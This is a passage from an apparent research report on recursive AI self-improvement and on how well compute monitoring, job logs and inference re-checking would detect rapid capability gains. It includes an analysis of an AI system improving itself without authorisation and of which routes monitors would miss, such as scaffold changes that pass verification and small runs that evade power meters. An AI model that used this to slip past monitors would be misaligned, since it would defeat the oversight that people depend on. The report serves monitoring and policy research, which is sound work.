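| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tasks | 0.31% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This comparison is easy to misread, because more pretraining usually improves a model at almost everything, while most enhancements help with one kind of task. The InstructGPT row is the extreme case. Fine-tuning had a huge effect on whether the model did what people asked and no effect on many other benchmarks.

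The gains may not multiply either. Two enhancements that each give a gain of 10 would give 100 together if they fixed unrelated weaknesses, but barely more than 10 if both mainly prevented the same arithmetic errors. In one surveyed case, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data gave a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and over 67 on maths. When the developers also took a majority vote over many answers, the lower limit on the gain rose to 2,000 on maths but only to 6 on science. Davidson and colleagues left open how much all the enhancements could achieve together, and had little confidence in any single figure.

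Later work has dealt with two of these problems. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function f(C), so that an improvement can be worth 2 on a small training run and 20 on a large one. A broader test reduces the dependence on one task. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 15 points on this index for every tenfold increase in training compute. This gives a conversion:

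compute-equivalent gain = e^(index points gained ÷ 6.5)

A scaffold that raised a model's score by 5 points across the whole index would improve it about as much as multiplying its training compute by 2.2. The scaffold experiments in the previous section used one to three benchmarks each, too few for this conversion, so their large gains on bug reports are weak evidence of how much training the scaffolds could replace.

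Estimates of yearly progress give another check. Cunningham and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of pretraining methods, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all methods together. Dividing the overall estimates by the pretraining figure implies that improvements outside pretraining are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 3.3 each year. This is crude because the estimates come from different methods and periods, but the range is well below the product of the gains in the 2023 survey.

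### Whether scaffold gains level off

An improvement to one part of a system runs out of effect when other parts become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts of a system start out using equal resources, and AI makes one perfectly efficient but can't improve the other, the whole system becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving. Some parts, such as kernels, also have a hard limit on how efficient they can become.

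Something similar seems to happen with scaffolds. DGM, HGM and ELITE search in very different ways, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash they ended within three points of one another on SWE-bench Pro. The model, the benchmark or both seem to limit the scores. Some tasks may be faulty or nearly impossible, and scores near the top of any test have little room to rise.

It's less clear whether scaffold gains shrink as models get stronger. ELITE removed 64% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures on that benchmark and 41% of the stronger Claude Opus 5.5's. But Opus also started with a better scaffold, so either the model or the scaffold could explain the smaller gain. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, several enhancements worked only on sufficiently large models, and step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones. A stronger model may no longer need some scaffolding, such as reminders to check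 its work, but may be able to use tools that a weaker model would misuse.

Gains also tend to slow over successive rounds, as they did for the agents that trained other models and kept to their first strategy. According to the newsletter Turing Post, such agents can try a different approach when a person points them towards one. This suggests that the slowdown comes at least partly from a weakness in how they search, and could go away as they get better at research.

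A scaffold whose gains have levelled off on one model can still improve the next, as MGM's did, though not every scaffold carries over. Combining changes to the scaffold with changes to the model's weights can also raise the limit. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) summarises SIA, a system that made both kinds of change to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and achieved larger gains than either kind did alone. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, directed the changes, so this does not show that gpt-oss-120b could have made them by itself.

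### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If small training runs only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, its original weights limit how far it can improve, however much it is tuned. Researchers argued throughout 2025 about whether small runs can do more than that.

Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They let each version make many attempts at a problem, up to hundreds, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good answers more likely but added no new ones, and that it narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Training on the output of a stronger model did extend that range.

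Researchers at Nvidia responded in ProRL that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed however many attempts it made. It improved most on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some tasks that the original model already did well, long training added little or narrowed the model's range, as Yue and colleagues had found.

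The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256, so an experiment that allows 256 attempts would usually record that the model can't solve it. If training raises the success rate to one in two, the model has strictly speaking only become more reliable, but for practical purposes it has gained an ability. The test can also overstate the original model's ability, because one of its hundreds of guesses at a short numerical answer will sometimes be right by luck.

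The token comparison by Akgül and colleagues supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for ordinary runs, but it doesn't rule out larger changes from longer training. ProRL ran for 2,000 steps, compared with 200 in the run described earlier, which took 200 H100-hours. There is therefore probably a limit on what a small fine-tune can do, but one that a system can raise with more compute and a wide enough supply of problems it can check.

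### Better software on a fixed set of chips

A much larger claim is that better software could set off an intelligence explosion without any new chips. The best-known model of this is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by Forethought. The model starts when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. It assumes that an AI company then replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour while its stock of chips stays the same.

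In the model, S is the quality of the company's software. Better software provides more AI labour, and more labour improves the software further. Three numbers control the speed of this loop. The share of progress that comes from labour and not from experiments is α, λ describes how much researchers lose by working in parallel, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each time S doubles, the time until the next doubling changes by a factor of

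2^(β − λα)

Progress speeds up if the returns to research, λα ÷ β, are above 1. The central estimates of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a ratio of 1.2 and make each doubling about 3% faster than the last. The model lowers this ratio step by step as software nears its ultimate limits, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

They ran the model many times with different values and got these forecasts:

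| Progress at the recent rate | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The percentages assume that AI can already do all the research and that nobody pauses for safety or legal checks, so they are not the chance that an explosion will happen. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%.

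Most of the result seems to come from one input, the initial speed-up in software progress from full automation. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress, and fitting in ten takes twenty. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, their central guess, the company can fit three years into one without any further acceleration. Their distribution for the initial speed-up runs from 2 to 32, with a 60% chance that it exceeds 6 and a 17% chance that it exceeds 20. These probabilities are close to their forecasts for fitting three and ten years of progress into one. The feedback loop is mainly needed to keep progress from slowing down too soon.

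The evidence for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, some estimates from other forecasters and a simple economic formula, which mostly gave figures between 5 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious. The returns to research are just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software, raise it to 4 to account for better capabilities and post-training enhancements, then lower it to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and ideas that get harder to find. A few different judgements would give a value below 1. Ho and Whitfill get a value below 1 after allowing for compute bottlenecks, according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using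 data on four AI companies, but the findings were inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers.

### How much of that progress needs retraining

"Software" in this model includes scaffolds and fine-tunes, but also better pretraining methods and data, which help only after the company trains a new AI model. The number of chips is fixed, but it is large. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy 2.9 million H100s for 100 days. The explosion they describe would happen inside some of the largest data centres in the world, where anyone watching for training would see plenty of it, but might see nothing if they watched only for new chips.

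Retraining also takes time. In one version of the model, the training time has to halve whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, so a 100-day run would have to shrink to 12 or 13 days after three doublings. The company does this by using about a sixth of its software improvements to shorten training instead of making the AI more capable. The forecasts hardly change, with a 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one year.

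In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls this delay the "generation time", meaning the time it takes to go once around the loop. If it stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a definite date, however much each generation improves on the last. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Many economic models don't capture this because they assume that improvements take effect at once.

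ELITE took about half an hour for each round of rewriting an agent, while a frontier training run takes months. The routes with the smallest compute footprint are also the fastest, but they seem to level off after a modest gain. Frontier training has the most room for improvement, along with the largest footprint. A system limited to scaffolds and fine-tunes would probably improve in a short burst and then have to wait for a new base model.

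Davidson and Houlden accept part of this, noting that post-training enhancements may bring strongly diminishing returns on a fixed base model. When they counted only improvements that let the company run more copies of its AI, they still got returns to research of between 1 and 2, enough for progress to accelerate. Some of those improvements need little compute, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to a smaller model. However, they derived the estimate from improvements in training efficiency, and using those to get a model that needs less compute to run usually means training a new one.

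A fixed supply of chips may also limit how much better methods help. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over three years, that is a gain of 16-fold for a frontier company and 3.4-fold for a developer limited to small runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better methods don't help until the developer gets more chips.

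### How strong the loop is today

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability adds less extra speed, further progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign of acceleration yet.

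Naam credits a model from the Elasticity Institute for the chart of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues, who belong to the institute, calculate a smaller gap. They multiply how much software improves for a given growth in research effort, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when software improves. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

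Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor to 1, because methods have improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. The third factor is the 6.5 from the index conversion above. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the index scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points, and its staff came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

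The same formula shows the assumptions behind different views of the gap. If research speeds up by a total factor of k over those 16 points, the strength of the loop is 6.5 × ln(k) ÷ 16.

| Research speed-up over 16 points | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

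Naam's range corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence for much of the period, since technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The range now looks low for the leading companies. Kwa estimated a speed-up of 2.5 times for Anthropic, and Cotra estimated about 10. However, models had gained more points by the time of Cotra's estimate, which makes the speed-up per point smaller.

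All the rows also depend on that first factor being 1. If methods now improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the factor is 2.1 and a fourfold speed-up is enough for a self-sustaining loop. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Neither company publishes the figures that would settle this, so the loop could be several times too weak to sustain itself or already strong enough.

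METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicts Naam's view that there was no acceleration, but the assessment is open to question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned it and was about to sell shares to the public, and Smith notes that it relies on the company's own capability index. Even if the acceleration is real, it may not be self-sustaining. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find faster progress, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Such an acceleration would fade if the spending stopped growing.

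Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each capability gain on research to keep rising. Naam admits that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list limits, including data, experiments and chips, that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Losses at each step

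In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, disputes the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion more than the numbers. He argues that an explosion requires three things to be true at once: models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that AI will become central to AI development, but he expects friction to break these assumptions and make progress closer to linear than exponential.

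Long-run progress depends heavily on whether gains shrink from one round to the next. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale. If every later round also adds 10, progress is linear. If each adds 20% more than the one before, the tenth round adds about 52. If each adds 20% less, all rounds together add up to less than 50 points, however many there are. The first few rounds look much alike in all three cases.

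Lambert's main example of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can spend all night lowering one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the resulting model may not be more useful to people. The best researchers make many improvements work together without making anything else worse, and Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

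Much of the evidence since March fits this. The agents on PostTrainBench improved quickly, but they tuned a separate model for each test, so no single model had to do well on all of them. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the gains from DGM and HGM barely carried over to other benchmarks, although ELITE's gains did carry over.

DGM also provides some evidence of the amplification that Lambert doubts, since it did better when improved agents made the next changes than when the original agent made them all. But that was a single experiment, and it started from a very basic agent.

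The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has the best answer to Lambert's claim that research is too broad for AI to master. As Smith summarises it, AI research resembles mathematics, which AI has recently become very good at. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and both have results that a computer can check. AI models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours this year. Lambert's claim therefore looks weaker than it did in March.

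A mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it, but checking a new pretraining method can take millions of H100-hours. If AI research follows the same path as mathematics, progress should at first be fastest in kernels, scaffolds and narrow fine-tunes, which take less compute to check.

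## Estimating how much of a rapid gain monitoring would see

Suppose a developer's newest AI system scores 23 points higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than its previous one. By the conversion in the previous section, that gain is equivalent to using about 36 times as much training compute. Compute monitoring would detect only some of the work behind it. A short calculation can estimate how much, though its inputs are mostly judgements.

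### The calculation

1. Split the gain into routes, such as a larger training run, new training methods and changes with a small footprint (fine-tunes, scaffolds and longer reasoning).
2. Express each route's contribution as a multiplier m in effective compute. For a scaffold or a fine-tune, m is its compute-equivalent gain.
3. Choose a monitor, and give each route a chance v that this monitor notices it.
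4. Calculate the visible share:

visible share = Σ v·ln(m) ÷ Σ ln(m)

The estimate uses logarithms because the gains multiply. Gains of 4× from a run, 3× from methods and 3× from small changes combine to give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36×. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that can be divided between the routes. On the index, the three contributions are about 9, 7 and 7 points.

Here, a monitor "notices" a route if it picks out the work and somebody recognises that it makes the AI more capable. A record that some chips were busy isn't enough.

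The numbers in this example are invented for illustration:

| Route | m | ln(m) | v | v·ln(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | 4 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| New methods | 3 | 1.10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.55 |
| Small-footprint changes | 3 | 1.10 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Total | 36 | 3.58 | | 1.32 to 1.98 |

The visible share is 1.32 to 1.98 divided by 3.58, or about 37% to 55%. Without the large run, it is 0% to 30%.

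The 0.95 assumes that an inspector knows about the site and has a power meter there. New methods get a wide range because only near-frontier trials stand out from the background. Small-footprint changes get a low value because a facility meter misses nearly all of them.

The multipliers are harder to estimate than to combine. For the larger run, m is the new run's FLOP divided by the old run's, which an evaluator can get from hardware records. For small-footprint changes, the evaluator can test the new system with and without them. The multiplier for new methods is whatever remains, here 36 ÷ (4 × 3) = 3, so errors in the other figures carry over into it. If the index score could be off by 3 points in either direction, the multiplier for new methods could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.8.

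A developer's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, can narrow down the source of a rapid gain. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Scaffolds don't affect it either, so a drop in loss comes from a bigger pretraining run or from better pretraining methods and data.

The formula also assumes that each route would have brought the same gain without the others. Suppose a new scaffold does nothing for the old model but brings a threefold gain on a model trained with four times the compute. If the scaffold comes second, it gets credit for the threefold gain. If it comes first, it gets none, and the training run gets credit for the whole twelvefold gain. Averaging the two orders gives the run 78% of the combined gain, compared with 56% if the two were independent. Pachocki,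 OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. That view would push many estimates in the same direction.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one part of the example at a time. Except where it says otherwise, v keeps its original ranges.

| Change to the example | Visible share |
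|---|---|
| None | 37% to 55% |
| Larger run worth 8 instead of 4 | 46% to 62% |
| Larger run worth 2 | 23% to 46% |
| No larger run | 0% to 30% |
| Monitor has only a 0.5 chance of noticing the larger run | 19% to 38% |
| New methods vary from 0 to 0.5, small-footprint changes stay at 0 | 37% to 52% |
| Small-footprint changes vary from 0 to 0.1, new methods stay at 0 | 37% to 40% |

The estimate depends most on the share of the gain that came from a large run. The chance of noticing new methods is second, and it moves the estimate by 15 percentage points, five times as much as the chance of noticing small-footprint changes. A week spent finding out whether there was a large run, and how big it was, would therefore improve the estimate much more than a week spent on whether a meter might catch 5% or 10% of scaffold searches.

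The speed of the gain is also evidence. A frontier run takes months, so if a system improves sharply within two weeks and its developer has released no new base model, the "no larger run" row applies. But we can learn little from a sudden jump at a model's release, because the model's training run may have started half a year earlier.

### The chance of an alarm

A visible share of 37% might suggest that the developer would probably escape notice. In the example, it would almost certainly not. If the monitor's chances of noticing each route are independent, the chance that it notices at least one is

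chance of any alarm = 1 − Π(1 − v)

where Π means multiplying together the chances of missing each route. This gives 95% to 98% with the large run, and 0% to 55% without it.

The visible share is an average over the whole gain, including the parts nobody sees, whereas the chance of an alarm depends mostly on the most conspicuous step, however little of the gain that step supplied. If that step is necessary, noticing it can expose the entire effort. For example, an inspector who missed two years of experiments still has a good chance of catching the run that uses their results, and can then ask to see the rest of the work.

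An alarm is a poor guide to the size of the gain, though. An inspector who measured the run correctly would find four times the previous compute and might expect a fourfold gain in effective compute, when the real gain would be 36-fold. The chance of an alarm is the right measure for a ban on large runs, but forecasting what a developer's AI can do calls for the visible share.

### An AI company with a large fleet

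In the company's case, the choice of monitor changes the answer more than anything in the sensitivity table. An outsider who watches only total power draw might have a 0 to 0.2 chance of noticing a large run, since the company can move chips from serving users. With the multipliers from the example and no chance of noticing the other routes, that outsider sees less than 8% of the gain. The inspector with a meter sees 37% to 55% of it.

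Audited job records could let monitoring see more of a rapid gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips and let an outside auditor check the log. For a research job, the log would record its owner, its code and datasets, and any agent that started it. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the transcript where customers' privacy terms allow it. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.

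Such logs would let an auditor read what an agent was doing, which a power meter cannot show. With them, v might be 0.7 to 0.95 for new methods and 0.2 to 0.7 for small-footprint changes. If these guesses are right, the logs would bring the visible share to between 64% and 87%.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust against cheating, but they think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of the fleet, the error at a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 100,000 chips, enough to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a little over nine months or to run thousands of scaffold searches at once.

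The company case also shows why an acceleration is harder to see than ordinary progress. A company might get half its progress from larger runs and half from everything else. If AI then doubles the overall rate while the runs keep growing as before, larger runs supply only a quarter of the progress. A monitor that notices only those runs would see 24% of the progress, down from 48%, and none of the extra progress. This is close to METR's account of Anthropic, where faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

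OpenAI's pretraining offers a second real case. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit a line with one bend to the loss (log-perplexity) of the company's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. So if OpenAI's runs kept growing at their earlier rate, larger runs explain at most a seventh of the recent fall, and a monitor that noticed only the larger runs would miss the rest.

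The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI may have started training much larger models in 2026, in which case monitoring would have seen far more of the gain. The test data also came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the loss curve mostly measures how well the models predict code. Someone would need both the loss curve and the FLOP of each run to determine how much of the fall in loss came from model size.

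### A state bound by a limit on training

A state that keeps to its limit has no run above that limit for monitors to notice, so the visible share is 0% to 30% by the original figures. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods would give a developer confined to small runs a 3.4-fold gain in effective compute over three years. With another threefold gain from small-footprint changes, the state would still improve its best system about tenfold without breaking any rule. An inspector who noticed some of this research would have no violation to report unless the agreement also covered research.

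Suppose the state cheats with a run worth 4 at an undeclared site, which inspectors have a 50% chance of finding. The visible share is 19% to 38%, but the chance of catching a violation is 50%, because the run is the only illegal step. If the state needs a second run a year later and the chances are independent, the chance of catching at least one rises to 75%. The chances probably aren't independent, since a site that escaped notice once is more likely to escape it again.

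A run that breaks the limit may also produce a much bigger jump than its size suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain why in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which examines a limit on how low a model's pretraining loss may go, but the argument also applies to a cap on FLOP. Under a cap, developers keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use in full. If a developer breaks the rule or the rule lapses, it can apply all of these methods at once and catch up very quickly. Suppose the state has unused methods that would triple effective compute, but only in runs above the limit. A run with four times the permitted compute would then give it a model with twelve times the effective compute, while a perfectly accurate meter would show only the fourfold increase.

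### An AI system improving itself without authorisation

The first number to estimate here is the compute needed just to run the system. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Allowing a quarter extra for the text that each copy is working on gives

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.25 ÷ 80 billion

The outside guess used earlier puts a frontier model at 5 to 10 trillion parameters or more. A model with 5 trillion parameters stored at half a byte each needs about 40 H100s, and one with 10 trillion at one byte each needs about 160. These installations would draw roughly 55 and 220 kilowatts. If 1.2 trillion parameters are active and utilisation is 10%, the larger installation produces about 6,500 tokens a second, enough for 130 copies working at 50 tokens a second. An installation just large enough to hold such a model can therefore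 run as many copies as a sizeable research group has members, although it is far too small to train a successor.

A system that reaches its model through a hosting company needs none of these chips, but it can change only its scaffold and how much inference it uses.

For a system with its own weights, an illustrative split might be factors of 1.5 from new training methods, 1.5 from fine-tunes and 2 from scaffolds and longer reasoning, which multiply to 4.5. The factor for new methods is low because a thousand H100s can't test ideas near frontier scale in a reasonable time. Fine-tunes are listed separately from scaffolds because an instrument on the chip can recognise fine-tunes but not scaffolds. A facility meter would probably detect nothing. Counters on every chip, with a 0.8 chance of detecting each of the two kinds of training and no chance of detecting the rest, would give a visible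 share of 43% and a 96% chance of at least one alarm.

In this case the necessary step is running at all, and the system has no permission to do any work, even plain inference. The owner of the chips can therefore tell that something is wrong by finding dozens of them working for no approved user, without having to recognise self-improvement. The visible share therefore matters less than it did for the company, where every kind of job has an innocent explanation.

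### What a pause in large runs would change

Anthropic recently delayed its next model's pretraining, the most conspicuous route to AI self-improvement, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

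The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Lifland's main reason is that research and development continue during the delay, and the postponed run can use what they find. Larsen and colleagues add two arguments about limits on pretraining in general. First, a company can catch up quickly by using the stock of unused methods. Second, today's base models may already be good enough. They find it plausible that further post-training alone could produce an AI that does research as well as the best people, and that this AI could then build smarter ones under a cap on pretraining.

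The delay postpones one run and cancels none, so the figure of 2 to 3 days out of 42 doesn't mean that large runs supply only 5% to 7% of progress. A two-year ban on all larger runs would be a very different experiment. Amodei and the modellers also measure different things, since a company can lose its place in a race through a six-week delay that has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

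An outside inspector could confirm fairly easily that Anthropic had started no frontier run before January. But if the model is even roughly right, this would reveal very little about how fast the company was moving. Pachocki's view suggests it would reveal more, because if other techniques mostly draw on what pretraining provides, delaying pretraining should delay more of what follows.

### Waiting before a new model does research

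Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training, during which a company may not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This targets the feedback loop directly, and in the same model it has a bigger effect:

| Measure | Best AI does research as well as top humans | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
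|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians. For the longer wait, he gives medians for a range of 60 to 90 days (3.5 to 5 months in the second column), and the table assumes that the lower figure is for 60 days. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), for which Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves. They say the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

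By the time of superintelligence, each delay is still two to three times as long as the wait itself. That makes sense if the company has to wait again for each improvement. In Ord's terms, the rule lengthens the generation time, and the extra days add up over several generations.

A limit on research compute has a larger effect in these estimates. Larsen and Dean (2026), whose blog post presents the job-log proposal, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, that research uses 64%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting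 benefits.

The exact figures deserve little trust. All but the estimates for caps come from one model, so the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is not independent evidence. The figures for a 60 to 90-day wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland acknowledges is generous. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it a reason to stress how little the smaller measures achieve, though it supports the waiting period and only asks for a longer one.

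The underlying forecast is even less certain than the delays. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a gain on a test reflects real value, because that is hard to measure. This one change moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of twenty months, which is longer than any delay in these estimates.

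The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, because it depends on which part of the loop each measure affects. A power meter can verify a delay in pretraining, but that measure has the smallest modelled effect. Its readings can't show whether the model writing the experiments finished training 10 or 70 days ago, because the work is ordinary inference in either case. To check a waiting period, an auditor needs records of which model each research job used and when that model was trained.

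## Evidence that could reveal what compute monitoring misses

Job records, a model's outputs, tests of finished agents, and people who work inside a company can provide information that a power meter can't. The table matches each route that compute monitoring tends to miss with the evidence most likely to reveal it.

| Route | Evidence | Access it needs | Use against an unauthorised system |
|---|---|---|---|
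| Small fine-tune | Re-running a sample of declared inference | The declared weights, prompts, answers and random seeds | Only while its outputs pass through checked servers |
| Better scaffold | Repeated tests of the whole agent, or the text of its requests | The agent itself, or the model provider's logs | Tests rarely, logs yes |
| Longer reasoning, more copies | Token counts for each account and job | The host's logs | Yes, if it uses a host |
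| Faster software | Tokens produced per chip-hour | Serving logs and a count of chips | Not if it controls the logs |
| New training methods | Research speed, evaluators placed in the company | Internal data and interviews with staff | None |

### Re-running declared inference

If an AI company declares that some of its chips serve a certain model, a verifier with a trusted copy of that model can run a sample of prompts and answers through it and compare the results. The verifier can't require identical text, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers depends on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even with random sampling switched off.

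Their own method removes most of this variation. A model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. Common serving software adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The random numbers come from a seed. If provider and verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers, so an honest provider's choice can differ only where rounding tips a near tie. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls short of its own:

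δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on trusted hardware.

With 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separated a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the provider might honestly be using either of two types of chip, because the verifier then had to tolerate more variation.

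The provider does no extra computation. The verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. Checking 1% of the output of 1,000 chips would therefore occupy two or three chips. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

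### Why a fine-tune can fail the check and a scaffold can't

The check tests whether the declared weights would produce a given answer from its prompt and seed. It can detect a fine-tune, because the changed weights produce different scores from the verifier's copy. It doesn't detect a better scaffold, because a scaffold changes the prompts, which the verifier takes as given. A rewritten control program could double an agent's success rate, and every token would still match the verifier's calculation.

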